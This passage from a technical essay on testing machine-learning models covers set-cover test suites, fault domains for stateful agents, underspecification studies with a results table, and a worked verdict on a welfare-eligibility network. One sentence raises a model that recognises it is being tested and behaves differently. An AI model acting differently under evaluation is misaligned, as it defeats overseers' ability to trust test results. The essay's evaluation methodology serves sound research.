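The number of cases a suite needs depends less on how many rival rules there are than on how often they disagree with the intended one. With ten boxes, there are 1,024 rules that each require a particular set of boxes to be marked "yes" (including the rule that requires none and accepts every form). Distinguishing any one of these rules from the rest takes at most ten cases. But distinguishing the rule that accepts every form from the 1,024 rules that each reject exactly one form takes all 1,024 cases, because each case rules out only one rival. A few cases can therefore rule out a missing condition, but not isolated exceptions.

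Most testers have no proof about the form of the model's rule, only a list of rival rules it might have learned instead of the intended one. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest suite for such a list is the same as the set covering problem, for which no fast exact method is known. A simple approximation is to choose the case that exposes the most rivals, cross those rivals off, and repeat until none are left. The resulting suite is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. If a model passes, the tester can conclude only that it does not use any rule on the list.

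Some plausible assumptions do little to shorten a test suite. Assuming that an extra paid year never counts against a claimant reduced the cases for the contributions condition from 32 to 15, but a similar assumption does not always keep a suite short, even when the rule is short. In rules built only from "and" and "or", changing a "no" to a "yes" can never turn acceptance into rejection. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that even some fairly short rules of this kind need a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features.

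A neural network's rule may not have any of these simple forms. The tester can test an assumption about the form by adding random cases from the same range, and one unexpected answer is enough to reject it. If all the answers are as expected, the random cases support the bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, which depends on how the tester drew the cases and not on the form of the rule.

#### Systems that remember

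An agent's answer can depend on what happened earlier, so a single test is a sequence of inputs. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why no finite suite can guarantee that such a system is correct. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty system can behave correctly for *N* inputs and go wrong on the next. Testers therefore begin with a fault domain, a set of possible systems that they assume includes the one under test.

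The classic assumption is a limit on the number of states, the different conditions that the system's memory can be in. One of Vaandrager and Melse's examples is a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. Suppose it should unlock after a coin and lock again when somebody pushes through. If the tester knows that the real turnstile has at most two states, three tests are enough, each beginning with the turnstile reset:

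- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push.

The turnstile should be locked at the first push in the first test and free at the first push after a single coin. These two results show that the turnstile has two different states, and we assume it has no others. The final push in each test then shows which state the previous action led to. The tests therefore cover both actions in both states.

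A turnstile that jams after its hundredth coin would pass all three. It has to count coins, so it has at least 100 states and violates the assumption. The standard suites grow exponentially with the number of extra states they allow for. Vaandrager and Melse add that testers of black boxes usually have no sensible way to set a low limit, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. A welfare agent that kept 20 yes-or-no notes about earlier claims could have about a million states.

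They propose assuming instead that every extra state lies within a few steps of a situation the tests already reach. This assumption allows for many more faulty systems, and they prove that two established methods produce test suites that catch all of them. It still excludes the turnstile that jams after 100 coins. Testers can rarely justify either assumption for a language-model agent, which is a good reason to clear the agent's memory between claims where the job allows it.

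All these conclusions also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Behavioural tests alone can't establish this for a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

### Models with equal accuracy and different behaviour

Researchers have trained the same kind of model repeatedly to check whether training in practice leads to much the same rule each time, which would make the surviving rivals only a mathematical curiosity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on ordinary held-out cases. Which of these models results may then depend on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start of training. D'Amour and colleagues looked for differences between the models with stress tests,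 which use specially chosen or altered inputs to check behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from different random starting values and tested them on ordinary and heavily pixelated photographs. In another, they produced 100 versions of BERT and tested whether the models' choices about whom a pronoun refers to followed the actual share of women in each job. The sentences contained enough information to identify the right person without such stereotypes.

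McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on natural language inference, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer, and tested them on HANS, a targeted suite. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, further trained a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds. They compared its error rates on more speech of the kind used for training and on Common Voice, a collection not used in that training.

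| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (D'Amour and colleagues) | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated pictures: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 100 BERT models, pronouns (D'Amour and colleagues) | Accuracy 96.0–96.5% | Correlation with women's share of each job: 0.26–0.51 |
| 100 BERT models, inference (McCoy and colleagues) | Accuracy 83.6–84.8% | Sentence pairs with subject and object swapped: 0–66.2% |
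| 6 speech models (Ginjala and colleagues) | Word error rates within 0.04 points of each other | Word error rates up to 8.57 points apart |

The HANS result comes closest to testing a condition. A model has to use word order to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't guarantee "the lawyer visited the doctor". Some of the 100 models got none of these pairs right and others got about two thirds right, yet their ordinary scores were within 1.2 points of each other. On the wider group of pairs where the word-overlap rule fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. BERT's 16% in the original HANS study was therefore one result from a wide range.

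The other tests show that behaviour differed, but not which rules the models followed. A classifier may do badly on pixelated pictures for many reasons. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy between skin types, but the variation was larger than random sampling would easily explain for only one of the four types they checked.

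The model with the worst score on Common Voice had the best score on the ordinary test, so Ginjala and colleagues could rule out a failed training run as the explanation. A larger model showed a smaller gap between tests, with differences of 0.06 and 2.66 points across three runs. Training on more speech, and more varied speech, reduced the effect of the random seed on most measures but did not remove it. All this evidence comes from models much smaller than today's leading language models.

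Retraining also helps to explain a failure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from training data that favour the wrong rule, in which case all the copies should share the fault. The welfare networks trained on 2,400 mixed-failure cases show both patterns. On the distance set, their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points around 50%, so practically every network had the same fault. On the age set, the standard deviation was 4.01 points, so training more copies and keeping the best might improve the handling of age a little. To improve the handling of distance, the developers would need different data.

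### Do reasons matter if the answers are right?

A developer might reply that a benefits office wants correct decisions, whichever conditions produced them. In 1993, Bench-Capon accepted this argument for image and speech recognition, where he thought a correct answer was justification enough.

The objection depends on an ambiguity in "the answers are right", because answers can be right on ordinary cases and wrong on others. Testers use a dedicated test set to find the wrong ones. If a model accepts a five-year-old for a pensioner's benefit, the tester objects because the answer is wrong. A model that answers correctly throughout the range uses the condition in the sense defined above, so the tester has no further objection.

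High accuracy on ordinary cases may also disappear when the circumstances of use change, even if the network and the law stay the same. Suppose the office adds an online questionnaire that turns away anyone who fails the spouse, absence, resources or contributions condition. The ineligible claimants who get through fail only on age or distance. The networks trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases accept about 70% of claimants who fail exactly one of these two conditions, so a sensible improvement to the service would expose a fault that had caused almost no errors before.

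Speech recognition has the same problem. In Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, the error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points between runs that scored almost the same on the ordinary test. The objection holds only if the test represents everyone who will use the system.

In law, decision-makers must also justify their decisions. Bench-Capon wrote that "the performance must also be justified", and Steging and colleagues point to the right to explanation in the EU's data protection law. If the office tells a rejected claimant that she is too young, but the model would have rejected her at any age, she may wait until she is 60 and apply again, only to be rejected again because of her savings.

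The duty to justify decisions is a weaker reason to test which conditions the model uses if an officer checks each claim against the rule, because that check justifies the decision whatever the model did. But an office that checks every claim in full gains little from the model. The duty therefore gives the strongest reason for testing when most decisions go unreviewed.

The objection holds in at least three situations, none of which applies to a benefits office. If a tester has run every case that can occur and found every answer correct, the model's internal reasons can't affect any decision. The objection also holds when someone can easily check each answer before relying on it. For example, if a program factors a large number, multiplying the factors shows whether it was right. And the objection is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the mix of cases is unlikely to change.

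### A verdict on one welfare network

Take a network with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases, whose scores equal the averages that Steging and colleagues report: 99.80% on the ordinary test set, 80.98% on single-failure data, 60.22% on the age set and 64.44% on the distance set. Its tester may write these three sentences:

1. **"On claimants generated in the same way as the training data, the network decides about 99.8% correctly."** The ordinary test set measures exactly this.
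2. **"The network does not use the age condition or the distance condition correctly over the ranges tested."** It was wrong about 40% of the claimants in the age set and 36% of those in the distance set, all of whom met the other five conditions.
3. **"The network's answers do respond to age, and to distance and type of patient in combination."** Without responding in this way, a model could expect at most 57.5% on the age set and 50% on the distance set. With 40,000 claimants in each set, chance doesn't explain scores this far above those limits.

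The tester may not write these three:

1. **"The network applies the other four conditions correctly."** Steging and colleagues built no dedicated sets for them, and ordinary accuracy can't fill the gap. The single-failure score suggests that the network makes mistakes on them too.
2. **"A benefits office can expect 99.8% of the network's decisions to be right."** That figure depends on rejected claimants failing about four conditions each. If half of the office's claimants were eligible and the others each failed exactly one condition, with the six conditions equally represented, the figure would be about 81%.
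3. **"The network accepts people who are too young because a good contribution record makes up for their age."** This might be true, but a network that simply set pensionable age far too low could have almost the same score on the age set.
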